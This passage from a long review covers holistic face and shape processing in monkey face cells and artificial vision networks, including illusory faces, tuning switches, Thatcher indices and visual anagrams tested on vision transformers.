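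Sites that preferred real faces also tended to prefer illusory ones. To find out why, the researchers cut the pictures into quarters and either shuffled the quarters or showed them one at a time. They also asked 100 people to rate from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face. The table gives the remaining difference between illusory-face pictures and their matched controls, as a percentage of the difference for intact pictures.

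| | Central sites | Anterior sites | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15.4% |
| Only the quarters with "eyes" | 75% | 78% | 15.5% |

People's ratings depended almost entirely on how the quarters were arranged. Their average rating fell from 7.23 to 1.84 when the quarters were shuffled, and the people who still saw faces tended to be those who said they had mentally reassembled the pieces. (The 15.4% in the table comes from the few who said they never did this.) For the monkeys' cells, the quarters containing the "eyes" produced most of the effect, although without the other quarters they show only an egg yolk or a hole in a belt.

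Someone who found a cell that fired for both real faces and illusory faces in frying pans would probably label it "sees a face here", which would fit its responses to the intact pictures but be wrong about what drives it. Ratings of how face-like the pictures looked explained at most about 2% of the variance in the responses of face-selective sites. Using a model fitted only to responses to ordinary objects, Sharma and colleagues could also predict which sites would prefer illusory faces, with correlations above 0.7.

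It isn't clear whether the monkeys saw the illusion. They look longer at these pictures, but they also like looking at small round things. If they don't see faces in objects like frying pans, the mismatch is between two species and isn't evidence that perception doesn't match face-cell activity within either one.

### Preferred axes that change

All these descriptions give a cell one kind of tuning throughout its response. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that this is wrong for many face cells. They recorded from ML and AM in three monkeys and, in the main experiment, showed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each picture with 60 numbers taken from a late layer of AlexNet, a network trained to classify images, and calculated two preferred axes for each cell, one from its responses to faces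 and one from its responses to objects. The two axes were uncorrelated, and neither could predict the responses used to calculate the other. If a cell had a single fixed axis, the two should have matched. This result partly meets Rossion and Taubert's demand for a test that could fail.

The researchers found the reason by recalculating the axes in 20-millisecond windows. From 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's two axes agreed, and both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie. At about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces reversed in the two main dimensions of the space, while the axis for objects stayed the same. This reversal took less than 20 milliseconds and happened in 62% of cells in ML and, slightly later, in 57% of cells in AM. The cells also became sensitive to finer details, such as the distance between the eyes or the sharpness of the chin.

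Shi and colleagues think the cells first help detect a face and then help tell which face it is. With enough cells, the later activity was better for identifying individuals. A decoder trained on the early activity failed completely on the later activity, and one trained on the later activity failed on the early activity.

So when the monkey is looking at a face, the label "responds more the more face-like the picture" fits many of these cells at 90 milliseconds and is close to backwards at 130. Averaging over the whole response mixes the two periods and may give a label that is wrong for both. Burnston's contextualism was meant for this situation. A cell needs one label for objects, two for faces, and a rule for when each applies. That list is still short, but it may grow. Liang She and colleagues showed monkeys 36 faces until they were familiar, then compared responses to those faces with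 responses to 1,000 unfamiliar ones. In AM, the axes for the two kinds of face were similar at first and diverged after about 105 milliseconds.

The switch is also an interaction of the kind that Waidmann and colleagues hardly found, because a feature's effect on the cell depends on whether the rest of the picture makes a face. The strength of the response doesn't seem to trigger the switch. Pictures of animals' bodies with the faces hidden drove the cells harder than some faces did, yet didn't cause the switch, while some degraded faces caused it despite driving the cells weakly. Waidmann and colleagues would probably have missed this interaction because their recombined faces were all still faces. If they all triggered the switch, swapping a mouth wouldn't have affected it.

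Shi and colleagues suspect that connections among neighbouring cells cause the switch in tuning, and a small simulated network in which cells inhibit one another produced similar reversals. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) notes that artificial networks with stable tuning may therefore be incomplete models of primate vision. Researchers have not yet tested how the switch affects what monkeys see.

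### A model in which the whole picture adjusts each part

Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2017), in *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons*, built a model that uses the whole image to distinguish a smiling mouth from the bottom of a boat, even when their curves have the same shape. The model has 400 units trained on faces and 400 trained on other objects. Each set learned to describe images as sums of a few local features, much as a sparse autoencoder describes activations, and the face units came to represent outlines, eyes, noses and mouths.

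The model processes a picture in three steps. Each set of units first describes the picture as well as it can. The model then compares the two descriptions and calculates the probability that the picture is a face. With equal odds to start with, this is

p(face) = exp(L_face) / [exp(L_face) + exp(L_object)]

where each L scores how well that set describes the picture with few active units. Finally, the model multiplies every face unit's value by p(face) and every object unit's value by the probability of an object.

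Suppose the curve gives the mouth unit a value of 5 in the first step. In a picture of a face, the scores might be −10 for the face units and −13 for the object units, so p(face) is about 0.95 and the mouth unit ends up at 4.8. In a picture of a boat, the scores might be reversed, and the unit ends up at 0.2. The effect of the same curve depends heavily on the rest of the picture, which is an interaction. The unit is still easy to label, and the interaction makes the label "mouth" correct. When Hosoya and Hyvärinen removed the last two steps, the face units responded almost as much to objects as to faces. But a researcher needs the probability as well as the labels to explain why the unit responds so weakly to boats.

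The model also reproduces some results from monkeys. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone had shown cartoon faces to monkeys and found that cells in the middle patch were about 2.2 times as sensitive to changes in a feature when it was part of a whole face as when it was alone. The model's ratio was 2.0. The ratio was still 1.5 without the model's last two steps, so this result provides only modest support for the mechanism, as Hosoya and Hyvärinen acknowledge. They also helped the model considerably by labelling its training pictures as faces or objects. Multiplying a response by a probability can weaken it but can't reverse it, so the mechanism alone doesn't explain the reversals that Shi and colleagues found.

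### Holistic effects from larger templates

Tan and Poggio (2014), in *Neural tuning size is a key factor underlying holistic face processing*, offer a simpler explanation. Their model has 1,000 units, each with a template that covers only a patch of a face. They varied only the size of the patches, from small patches that covered about one part, such as an eye or a nose, to large ones that covered several parts but less than half the face.

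To simulate the composite task, they dimmed the bottom halves of the faces to a tenth of their normal brightness, to represent a person's attempt to ignore them, and had the model answer "same" when two faces produced similar enough activity. With large templates, the model did better when the halves were misaligned, as people do, but with small templates it didn't, even though the small templates together covered the whole face. Large templates also increased the effects of inversion and of seeing a part within a whole face. Even a single unit with a large template could produce the composite effect.

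A researcher could describe any of these units by printing its template. Tan and Poggio think the word "holistic" may be misleading here, because a large template is neither indivisible nor different in kind from a small one. But they also say that their model is highly nonlinear, so its units may well respond to interactions between the parts they cover. A printed template shows those parts but not how they combine. The simulation also used only pairs with identical top halves, as in the standard composite task, so it has the same problem with bias towards one answer.

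Most of the cells that Waidmann and colleagues recorded followed one part of the face, so they don't look like large templates. If the brain uses large templates for faces, they may be in another region. Tan and Poggio expected them in the fusiform face area, a face-selective region on the underside of the brain, not in the occipital face area, which lies further back.

### Monkeys, people and populations

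A brain-scanning study in people fits that expectation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation*, had 13 students compare the eyes and mouths of two faces whose features were either in their normal places or scrambled. The students were right 84.7% of the time with normal faces and 72.7% with scrambled ones. In the right fusiform face area, the pattern of activity was more consistent across correct answers than across wrong ones, but only for normal faces. In the occipital face area, the pattern was more consistent across correct answers for both normal and scrambled faces.

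The statistical evidence for this difference in the fusiform area was fairly weak (p = 0.04). Each point in a brain scan also pools the activity of many neurons, so the pattern could come from cells that respond to whole faces, or from cells that respond to parts and become more reliable when the parts form a face. Still, the difference suggests that recordings from monkeys may not settle how people represent faces. According to Rossion and Taubert, monkeys don't have a fusiform gyrus, the fold of the brain that contains this area in humans.

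Even within monkeys, recordings from single cells may miss information that the population carries. Sharma and colleagues tested this by predicting people's ratings from weighted sums of all their sites. The sums explained 2.5% of the variation in ratings for central sites and 6.7% for anterior ones, only slightly more than single sites did. But a weighted sum would miss a code that depends on interactions between cells, and a few hundred sites are a tiny sample.

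Waidmann and colleagues suggest three places where holistic information might be. It could be in the middle patches, since turning a face upside down affects cells there much more than cells further forward. It could be in areas that receive signals from the face patches, such as the perirhinal cortex, which can link separate visual features. Or it could be in the anterior patches, in the timing of the cells' signals. An earlier study found that cells in the anterior inferotemporal cortex can signal the arrangement of facial parts by firing in synchrony, with no difference in how often they fire. For example, an eye cell and a mouth cell might each fire 20 times a second for both a normal face and a scrambled one, but fire at the same moments only for the normal face. A list of the cells with their correct labels and firing rates would then be identical for the two pictures.

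## Tests of vision networks with stimuli from perception research

Researchers can read every neuron's activation in an artificial network without electrodes, for as many pictures as they like. Many have still tested vision networks much as psychologists test people, by showing them scrambled, flipped or incomplete pictures and checking how the networks classify them. Others compare activation vectors. If rearranging the parts of a picture changes its vector a lot, the network is sensitive to their arrangement, regardless of how it classifies the picture.

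### Silhouettes cut up and rejoined

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, argued that networks become sensitive to shape when they learn to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Their networks could classify about 40% of objects from silhouettes alone, which seems impossible without some information about shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, asked what kind of shape information this was. They tested AlexNet and a deeper network, VGG-19, both trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million pictures.

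Neither network's first choice was right for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings, all of which were easy for people to recognise. VGG-19's top five answers included the right one for 20 of 40 solid black silhouettes. Given a bear whose outline was mostly straight lines, it suggested a warplane and a stretcher. Baker and colleagues suspected that it was recognising short stretches of outline and ignoring how they fitted together.

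To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and altered each in two ways. One version rearranged the parts but left most of the edges intact. The other kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge.

| | VGG-19: right answer in its top five | People: correct after a one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Edges jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% |

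If VGG-19 does add up local pieces of outline, unit-by-unit decomposition should work well on it, because labels for the pieces would explain much of how it reaches its answers. But the test used only six pictures, and the arrangement of the pieces did matter somewhat, since the network gave the right answer more than twice the probability, on average, when the silhouette was intact. The results with jagged edges are also hard to interpret. VGG-19 often classified the jagged shapes as poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so the edges may have served as evidence of curly fur, which could have outweighed information about overall shape that the network did have. Baker and colleagues recognise the general form of this difficulty and call it the latency problem.

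A similar caution applies to their pictures of one object with another's surface, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarizes the result as showing that the networks relied on texture. But VGG-19's first choice matched the texture for 4 of the 40 pictures, the shape for 5, and neither for most of the rest.

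Baker and Elder (2022) disturbed shapes more neatly by cutting an animal silhouette across the middle, mirror-reversing one half, and sliding the halves back into line. The resulting "Frankenstein" has an unbroken outline and nearly all its original edges, but half of the animal faces the wrong way. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, people did much worse with these pictures than with intact ones, while networks did about as well with both. Attempts to train networks to use the overall shape failed. Doshi and colleagues point out that the method leaves symmetric shapes, such as a vase, unchanged, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

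### The Thatcher illusion as a distance

*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) objected to judging networks' internal representations by their answers. It examined closure, the tendency to see a broken outline as a complete shape, by comparing activation vectors for complete shapes, aligned fragments, and disordered fragments.

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, extended this approach to 13 effects from psychology and neuroscience. One was the Thatcher illusion, where the flipped eyes and mouth stand out only in an upright face. As a statement about distances, this becomes

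Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

Here d_upright is the distance between the vectors for a normal face and its altered version when both are upright, and d_inverted is the same distance when both are upside down. If d_upright is 6 and d_inverted is 4, the index is 2/10, or 0.2. For raw pixels the index is zero, because turning both pictures upside down moves the differences between them without changing their size.

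The researchers calculated the index at every layer, using 20 pairs of faces and three networks of similar design. In VGG-face, trained to recognise people, the index rose steadily and stayed high to the end. In VGG-16, trained on the ImageNet categories, it was positive in some of the later layers but slightly negative in the last two. A copy of VGG-16 with random weights showed no effect. Training on faces therefore seems to matter more than the design of the network. Jacob and colleagues list the Thatcher effect among the effects of training on objects, but their results hardly support this. Of the five object-trained networks they tested, GoogLeNet still showed the effect in the last layer, but AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 did not.

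Training can also remove a holistic effect. People usually notice the shape of a large figure before those of the small figures that make it up. A similar index compares the effect of changing the large shape with that of changing the small ones. In the randomly initialised VGG-16, changing the large shape clearly had the greater effect. After training, only the early layers kept a slight advantage for the large shape, and in the later layers changing the small shapes had a much greater effect. All five trained networks ended up without the advantage for the large shape. Jacob and colleagues speculate that ImageNet encourages attention to detail because about 90 of its 1,000 categories are kinds of dog. If so, the results with scrambled silhouettes may reflect what the networks had to learn more than what such networks can represent.

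A sum of separate parts can produce a positive Thatcher index, so the index doesn't prove an interaction, even though it shows that the same change to the eyes has a bigger effect in an upright face than in an inverted one. Suppose a network has seen only upright, centred faces and has learned to register the details of eyes only in the upper half of a picture. Flipping the eyes of an upright face changes its vector. In an inverted face the eyes are in the lower half, so flipping them doesn't change the vector, and the index is positive. This network could still be additive, with one entry for "eyes the right way up, in the upper half" that contributes the same amount whatever the mouth looks like.

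The configural superiority effect, which Pomerantz and colleagues studied in people, is a better test for interactions. People find it easier to tell "(" from ")" when each has an extra ")" beside it, which makes "()" and "))". In an additive code, the extra bracket would add the same vector to both patterns, so the distance between them wouldn't change. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tests networks on stimuli of this kind and reports mixed results.

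Even a convincing interaction in an index calculated from whole-layer distances can't show whether single neurons carry the holistic effect, or which ones. For example, in a layer with two neurons, altering an upright face might move the activations from (0, 0) to (5, 0). The first neuron carries the whole effect, so a researcher could label it. In a second network, the same alteration might move the activations from (0, 0) to (3, 4). The distance is still 5, but both neurons contribute to it. Rotating an activation space can completely change what each neuron responds to, but it leaves every distance unchanged. The same is true of cosine distance, a common alternative, because it depends only on the angle between two vectors.

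### Training that rewards arrangement

To recognize faces, a network has to tell apart things whose parts are all in roughly the same places. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two networks trained to recognize faces, an Inception ResNet and a ResNet. They edited photographs of 48 women. Some edits changed the spacing of the features by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. Others swapped in another woman's eyes or mouth. They then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes.

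In both networks, changes in spacing moved the vector more than swapped features did. This was partly because the spacing edits also changed more of the raw image. But the distances between faces with different spacing were larger in the networks than in the pixels, while the distances between faces with different features stayed about the same. The networks therefore amplified spacing relative to features. Despite their different designs, the two networks also largely matched in which pairs of faces differed most (a correlation of 0.92).

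This settles whether face-trained networks register configuration, but a network, like a person, can still represent the spacing between parts of a face as one more feature in a list.

*Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2024) separated parts from arrangement more thoroughly by using patterns made of four handwritten letters. In the local task, every class of pattern had the same layout but a different set of letters. In the configural task, every class had the same four letters, L, R, N and M, but a different layout. The network received a pattern, possibly rotated or shrunk, and had to choose which of four candidates belonged to the same class. None of the four candidates' classes had appeared in training.

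The networks learned both tasks. For the configural task they needed more than four training classes, but then quickly reached their best performance and kept it when the researchers replaced the letters with ones that the networks had never seen in a pattern. When both letters and layout could identify a class during training, the networks later did better with layout alone than with letters alone. This may be due to the training pictures rather than a natural preference for wholes. The training included pictures shrunk to 40% of their size, in which each letter was about 8 pixels across and hard to read, while the layout was still fairly clear.

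Jang and colleagues ran a similar test with computer-generated faces. Networks trained to recognise people did better with faces that differed in configuration than with faces that differed in their features, but networks trained on ImageNet did not. The advantage for configuration was larger in a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, than in a ResNet-50. The researchers note that their results conflict with earlier work, in which networks failed to use global arrangement even after training designed to make them do so, and suggest that differences in the images or the training may explain the conflict.

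Recognising a layout still needn't involve interactions. Without the rotation and shrinking, a network could do it by adding up separate pieces of evidence, such as "something here" and "something there". In *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues ruled this out by using a rule that can't be learned by adding up separate pieces of evidence. Their pictures showed symbols inside a pentagon. One symbol could be near the centre or far from it, and two others could be close together or far apart. A picture belonged to the first group if both distances were large or both were small, and to the second group otherwise. As with the staircase light, anyone or anything that learns the rule has to combine the two distances.

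In the control pictures, the symbols themselves determined the group and their positions didn't matter. Twenty students learned both rules in about 300 trials each, and Zeng and colleagues then tested them with inverted, misaligned, partial and composite pictures. With the distance rule, the students became slower in all four tests. With the symbol rule, inversion and misalignment didn't reliably slow them, and if anything they were faster with partial pictures. For inversion, though, the difference between the two rules was too small to be reliable. So half an hour's practice with meaningless symbols can produce effects that people once thought were special to faces.

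Zeng and colleagues trained 20 copies of a ResNet-18 on each rule and ran the same four tests. The copies that learned the distance rule did worse in all of them. Inversion and misalignment also hurt the copies that learned the symbol rule, though much less, and these copies did better with partial and composite pictures. That improvement may come from the design, since each control picture contained a misleading symbol from the other group, and removing or replacing that symbol makes the choice easier.

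The composite test has a more serious weakness. It replaced one of the symbols that matter for the distance rule with a new one at a random distance from the midline. That distance is one of the two that the rule depends on, so any system that had learned the rule would do worse, however it represented the picture. In a composite face, by contrast, the top half still contains everything needed for the right answer.

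A second experiment used the order of three symbols instead of their distances, and effects again appeared in all four tests. Each symbol appeared equally often in each position in both groups. If each symbol were given a score for each position, the sum of the scores would have the same average in both groups, so no cutoff could separate them.

The ResNets reached over 95% accuracy on their training pictures, so those trained on the distance rule must have computed an interaction. A ResNet's outputs are weighted sums of the activations in its last hidden layer, so this layer must have a direction that separates the two groups, as the hidden layer of the staircase network does.

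### Larger training sets and newer networks

Most of the networks in the early studies were trained on ImageNet's labels, but newer ones often learn without category labels. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to fill in the many missing pieces of a picture, which should reward learning how distant parts fit together. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested one on the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three discs with wedges cut out of them seem to mark the corners of a triangle. Activations in some of its attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step) differed between the illusory triangle and the background. The difference disappeared when the researchers turned the discs so that the wedges no longer lined up.

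They also built a test of sensitivity to arrangement. For each photograph, a program produced two scrambled versions with similar local textures but a random layout. The network's odd one out was the picture whose vector was furthest from the other two. Most networks trained on labels did worse than the 32 people who took the same test, while masked autoencoders and CLIP did better than people in some cases. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, improved greatly with masked training, so sensitivity to arrangement doesn't require attention. Further training on ImageNet's labels lowered the scores regardless of the earlier training, which fits the loss of global advantage that Jacob and colleagues found.

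It's less clear that this training destroys information about arrangement. When Li and colleagues kept only the most active 20% of neurons and set the others to zero, the score of one such ConvNeXt rose from 69.8 to 94.6. The network seems to have kept much of the information, obscured by the weakly active neurons. The test may also be easier than it looks, because the researchers saved time by stopping the scrambling program after 10 steps rather than 100, and a network could identify the scrambled pictures by leftover noise. That might help explain why even the early layers of some label-trained transformers scored almost perfectly.

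Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, from image networks such as DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP to commercial systems such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Opus 4.6. One task was to sort 80 silhouettes into 16 categories. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the ten people they were compared with, so most of these models don't have the difficulty with silhouettes that VGG-19 had. Their accuracy doesn't show that they use the whole shape, because a model that recognised only a distinctive piece of the outline would also score well, and the task had no scrambled or Frankenstein versions to test for this.

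The models' mistakes are more informative. Athreya and Malladi measured whether each model failed on the same pictures as people more often than its accuracy would produce by chance. Suppose a model and a person are each right on 80% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they match on 84%, halfway between 68% and perfect agreement, the score is 0.5. Only four of the 34 more accurate models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The others may be relying on different information, though the errors don't show what it is.

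Masked autoencoders, which did very well at spotting rearranged photographs, were among the image networks whose errors on silhouettes least matched people's. The models' rankings also varied a lot between Athreya and Malladi's own tasks, which included picking the odd colour out of three and the odd object out of three. Like the human measures, these tests don't seem to measure one general capacity for seeing wholes.

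Geometric figures are useful here because what distinguishes them is often a relation between parts. No side of a square is square by itself. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, compared people with many convolutional networks and transformers on three tasks:

- **Quadrilaterals.** People had earlier picked out the odd shape among 11 kinds of quadrilateral, which shows how different each pair looks to them. Distances in the best networks, including versions of CLIP and DINOv3, had a correlation of nearly 0.9 with these human differences. A symbolic model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides managed 0.68, and adding it to a DINOv3 network didn't improve the prediction.
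- **More varied figures.** For 68 line figures, the best networks again predicted people's difficulties better than a symbolic model did. This time the symbolic model contributed something of its own, raising the best network's correlation from 0.54 to 0.71.
- **Drawings of things.** The networks had to match photographs and line drawings to pictures made of a few triangles, ellipses and other simple shapes. In the best network, DINOv3 base, the correct match ranked 2.2 on average out of 24. The researchers assumed that people would always rank it first.

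In the first two tasks, the size of the training set predicted a network's similarity to people far better than its design or number of parameters. In the third, the training method mattered most. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* likewise reports that DINOv2 matched people's judgements of quadrilaterals better than an older convolutional network did. Pajot and colleagues gave the networks an advantage by using whichever layer best matched the human data, while the symbolic model had only one version. Still, the gap on quadrilaterals is large and undermines the idea that vision networks are limited to local pieces of outline. A network can match people's judgements without explicit symbols for "parallel" or "right angle", but the distances don't show whether it has a neuron or direction for either.

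### Interactions in single neurons

Two of these studies also looked at individual neurons. Jacob and colleagues took 10,000 neurons from a late layer of VGG-16 and compared their responses to a pair of objects with their responses to each object alone. A neuron's response to the pair would equal the sum of its responses to the single objects if it added them, and half that sum if it averaged them. Across the neurons, the response was about 0.6 times the sum. For three objects it was 0.42 times the sum, where averaging would give 0.33.

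So a neuron that responds with 4 to a cup and 2 to a shoe would typically respond with about 3.6 to both, not 6. This is an interaction, because the cup contributes less when the shoe is there. But it does little to undermine the neuron's label, as long as we add a general rule that each object's contribution shrinks as the picture fills up. The random VGG-16 averaged perfectly only because every picture produced almost the same activations, so its response to the pair was the same as its response to either object.

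They also looked for neurons that respond to the relative size of two parts. As in the example with the four faces, this test used four pictures, with each part either small or large. The researchers chose the neurons in which the two sizes interacted most. In VGG-16's later layers, changing both parts in proportion altered these neurons' responses less than changing them in opposite directions. The effect was far smaller than in monkeys, and the random network showed a weak version of it. Some neurons' responses to one part therefore depend on the other, but because the researchers selected for strong interactions, the result doesn't show how common such neurons are.

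Jang and colleagues collected the 20 letter patterns that most strongly activated each neuron in a ResNet-50 and scored how consistently they came from one class:

S = 1 − H / log₂ N

H is the entropy of the classes among the 20 patterns, and N is the number of classes, here four. If all 20 come from one class, H is 0 and S is 1. If ten come from one class and ten from another, H is 1 bit, log₂ 4 is 2, and S is 0.5. Consistency in early layers was mostly for letters, and consistency for layout increased in later layers.

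This is the most direct evidence in these studies that single neurons can track an arrangement, and a researcher could reasonably label such a neuron with its layout. But the strongest 20 patterns show only the top of a neuron's range. A neuron that adds up evidence from four separate places would favour a particular layout just as consistently as one that responds only to the complete arrangement. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to move one letter at a time and check whether the effect depends on where the others are, much as Waidmann and colleagues did with the eyes and mouths of monkeys.

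## How vision transformers combine parts into wholes

Jang and colleagues used letter patterns to separate parts from their arrangement, but this worked only for networks trained on such patterns. To test networks already in use, researchers need pairs of pictures that contain the same parts but show different, recognisable things.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues made such pairs, called visual anagrams, with an image generator. One is a painting of a wolf that you can cut into 16 squares, four by four, and reassemble as a painting of an elephant. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once for the picture as it is (to fit "wolf") and once for the rearranged picture (to fit "elephant"). It then puts the second estimate back into the original order and combines it with the first, so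 the picture comes to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the animals are painted in black on grey, so colour and texture don't reveal which animal is shown.

The set has 72 pairs drawn from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which a network recognises both pictures. Random guessing would get one pair in 81, or 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including these:

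| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.61% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.67% |
| Three BagNets | ImageNet labels | 1.38% to 5.5% |

SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the supervised ViT-B/16 are transformers of the same size with similar ImageNet accuracy (74.96% and 76.35%), yet one got 56 pairs right and the other 17. The best networks scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. Training methods that make networks favour shape over texture hardly raised the score. The networks' scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with their scores on the original set.

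Because a network has to get both pictures right, the score exaggerates differences in accuracy on single pictures. If a network's successes on the two pictures were independent, recognising 88% of single pictures would give a score of about 77%, and recognising 49% would give 24%. A network that was bad at recognising painted animals would therefore score badly too. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can recognise single anagram pictures. But a network that ignored arrangement could still get half the pictures right, one in every pair. It would be more informative to know how often each network gives the same answer to both pictures of a pair. A low score also doesn't mean a network has no information about shape, since *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that supervised transformers, like other kinds, can use shape to separate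 objects from their backgrounds.

### What a correct pair proves

Suppose that a network's score for each animal is a sum over the 16 pieces, and that it makes no difference where a piece lies:

score = g(p₁) + g(p₂) + … + g(p₁₆)

Here g(p) is the evidence that piece p provides for a given animal, and each animal has its own g. The two pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so their sums contain the same terms in a different order. Each animal therefore gets the same score for both pictures, and the network gives the same answer for both. Since the right answers differ, the network can never classify both correctly, however complicated g is.

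This proof assumes that each piece provides the same evidence in both pictures, which is only roughly true. Doshi and colleagues trim the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels across, so pieces at the edge lose a strip. They mention rotating pieces as well as moving them, and g would have to ignore any rotation. Rearranging the pieces also creates new joins, where a network could find local evidence that differs between the two pictures.

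The BagNets are a good test of whether the joins between pieces reveal the animals, because they add up evidence from small windows (9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version) and ignore where each window lies. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, so about three-quarters of 33-pixel windows cross a join. If the joins revealed the animals, the 33-pixel BagNet should have done well, but it got only 4 of the 72 pairs. It is also a weaker network in general, with 61.28% accuracy on ImageNet, so a stronger one might get a little more out of the joins.

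A sum that takes account of position is a different matter:

score = g(p₁, place of p₁) + g(p₂, place of p₂) + … + g(p₁₆, place of p₁₆)

In a simple example, each picture has two places, left and right, filled by two pieces, A and B. The network classifies a picture as "wolf" if its total score is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. Piece A adds 1 on the left and subtracts 1 on the right, while piece B adds nothing in either place. AB, the wolf, therefore scores 1 and BA, the elephant, scores −1, so the network classifies both correctly. Yet the score is only a sum of separate contributions from each place, and A's contribution depends on where A is, not on B.

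A correct pair therefore proves that a network uses the arrangement, but not that the pieces interact. A real network probably doesn't rely on such a sum alone, because animals turn up anywhere in a photograph and a fixed table of places would often be wrong. The BagNets can't settle this, since they ignore position. One could fit such a sum to ordinary photographs of the nine animals and test it on the anagrams. A more direct method would be to swap two pieces and measure how much the scores change, then repeat the swap with the other 14 pieces in a different order. If the effect differed, the pieces would be interacting.

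### Blocking attention to distant patches

Patches in a standard vision transformer interact only through attention, so researchers can block attention to see what depends on it. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, whose 256 patches are much smaller than the 16 pieces of an anagram. The network also has a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them for the final classification.

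They altered one block at a time, where a block is one attention step and the perceptron after it. In the first condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, counted along rows and columns. In the second, it could attend only to patches farther away. The class token could attend to everything in both conditions.

The Configural Shape Score collapsed when a block in the middle of the network could use only nearby patches. The same restriction did much less harm in an early or late block, so a graph of the score against depth is U-shaped. Restricting a block to distant patches barely changed the score at any depth. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues suggest that early blocks process each patch fairly locally, middle blocks revise it based on the rest of the picture, and late blocks gather the results.

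The two conditions also differ in how many patches they remove. Only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself, so the first condition removes about 95% of the patches that a patch could attend to, and the second about 5%. A fairer comparison would leave each patch 13 distant patches chosen at random. If the network coped with those but not with the 13 nearest, the difference would be due to distance. The comparison with ViT-B/16 also has a weakness, because a score of 23.61% has less room to fall. However, Doshi and colleagues measured how much the class token changed as well, and that measure doesn't have the same problem.

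When only one block was altered, other blocks could make up for the damage. A further experiment on four sizes of DINOv2 therefore prevented attention to distant patches in every block before a certain point, or in every block after it. The final class token changed most as the range of altered blocks grew to include the middle ones, so later blocks apparently can't replace what the middle blocks do.

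*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that in both DINOv2 and a supervised ViT-B/16, how strongly patches attend to each other depends largely on their contents and much less on position alone. One patch's effect on another therefore depends on the contents of both, which is an interaction in the sense of γ. If each patch always took fixed shares from fixed places, the attention step would produce a plain weighted sum, with no interaction. The paper doesn't measure how much of the anagram score depends on the interaction between patches.

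### How the network keeps track of position

Attention by itself ignores the order of patches, so a transformer needs information about each patch's position. The standard ViT-B/16 uses absolute encodings, which add a learned vector for each position to the patch there, only at the input. Attention calculates how relevant patches are to each other by comparing a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from another. Rotary encodings (RoPE) rotate both vectors within attention, by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. If a vector from column 5 is rotated by 5θ and one from column 8 by 8θ, the comparison depends on their columns only through the difference, 3θ. The same offset between two patches therefore has the same effect anywhere in the image.

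In tests by Doshi and colleagues, ViT-B/16 networks with rotary encodings had anagram scores between 48.61% and 52.77%, compared with 23.61% for the standard version. Another encoding based on relative position gave 38.89%. Adding absolute encodings to the rotary ones made little or no difference. These results suggest that information about offsets between parts helps a network recognise wholes. But Doshi and colleagues don't say whether the networks were otherwise trained alike, so other differences may explain part of the gap. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) includes a rotary network and an absolute one trained with the same recipe. Anagram scores for such a pair would be better evidence of the encodings' effect.

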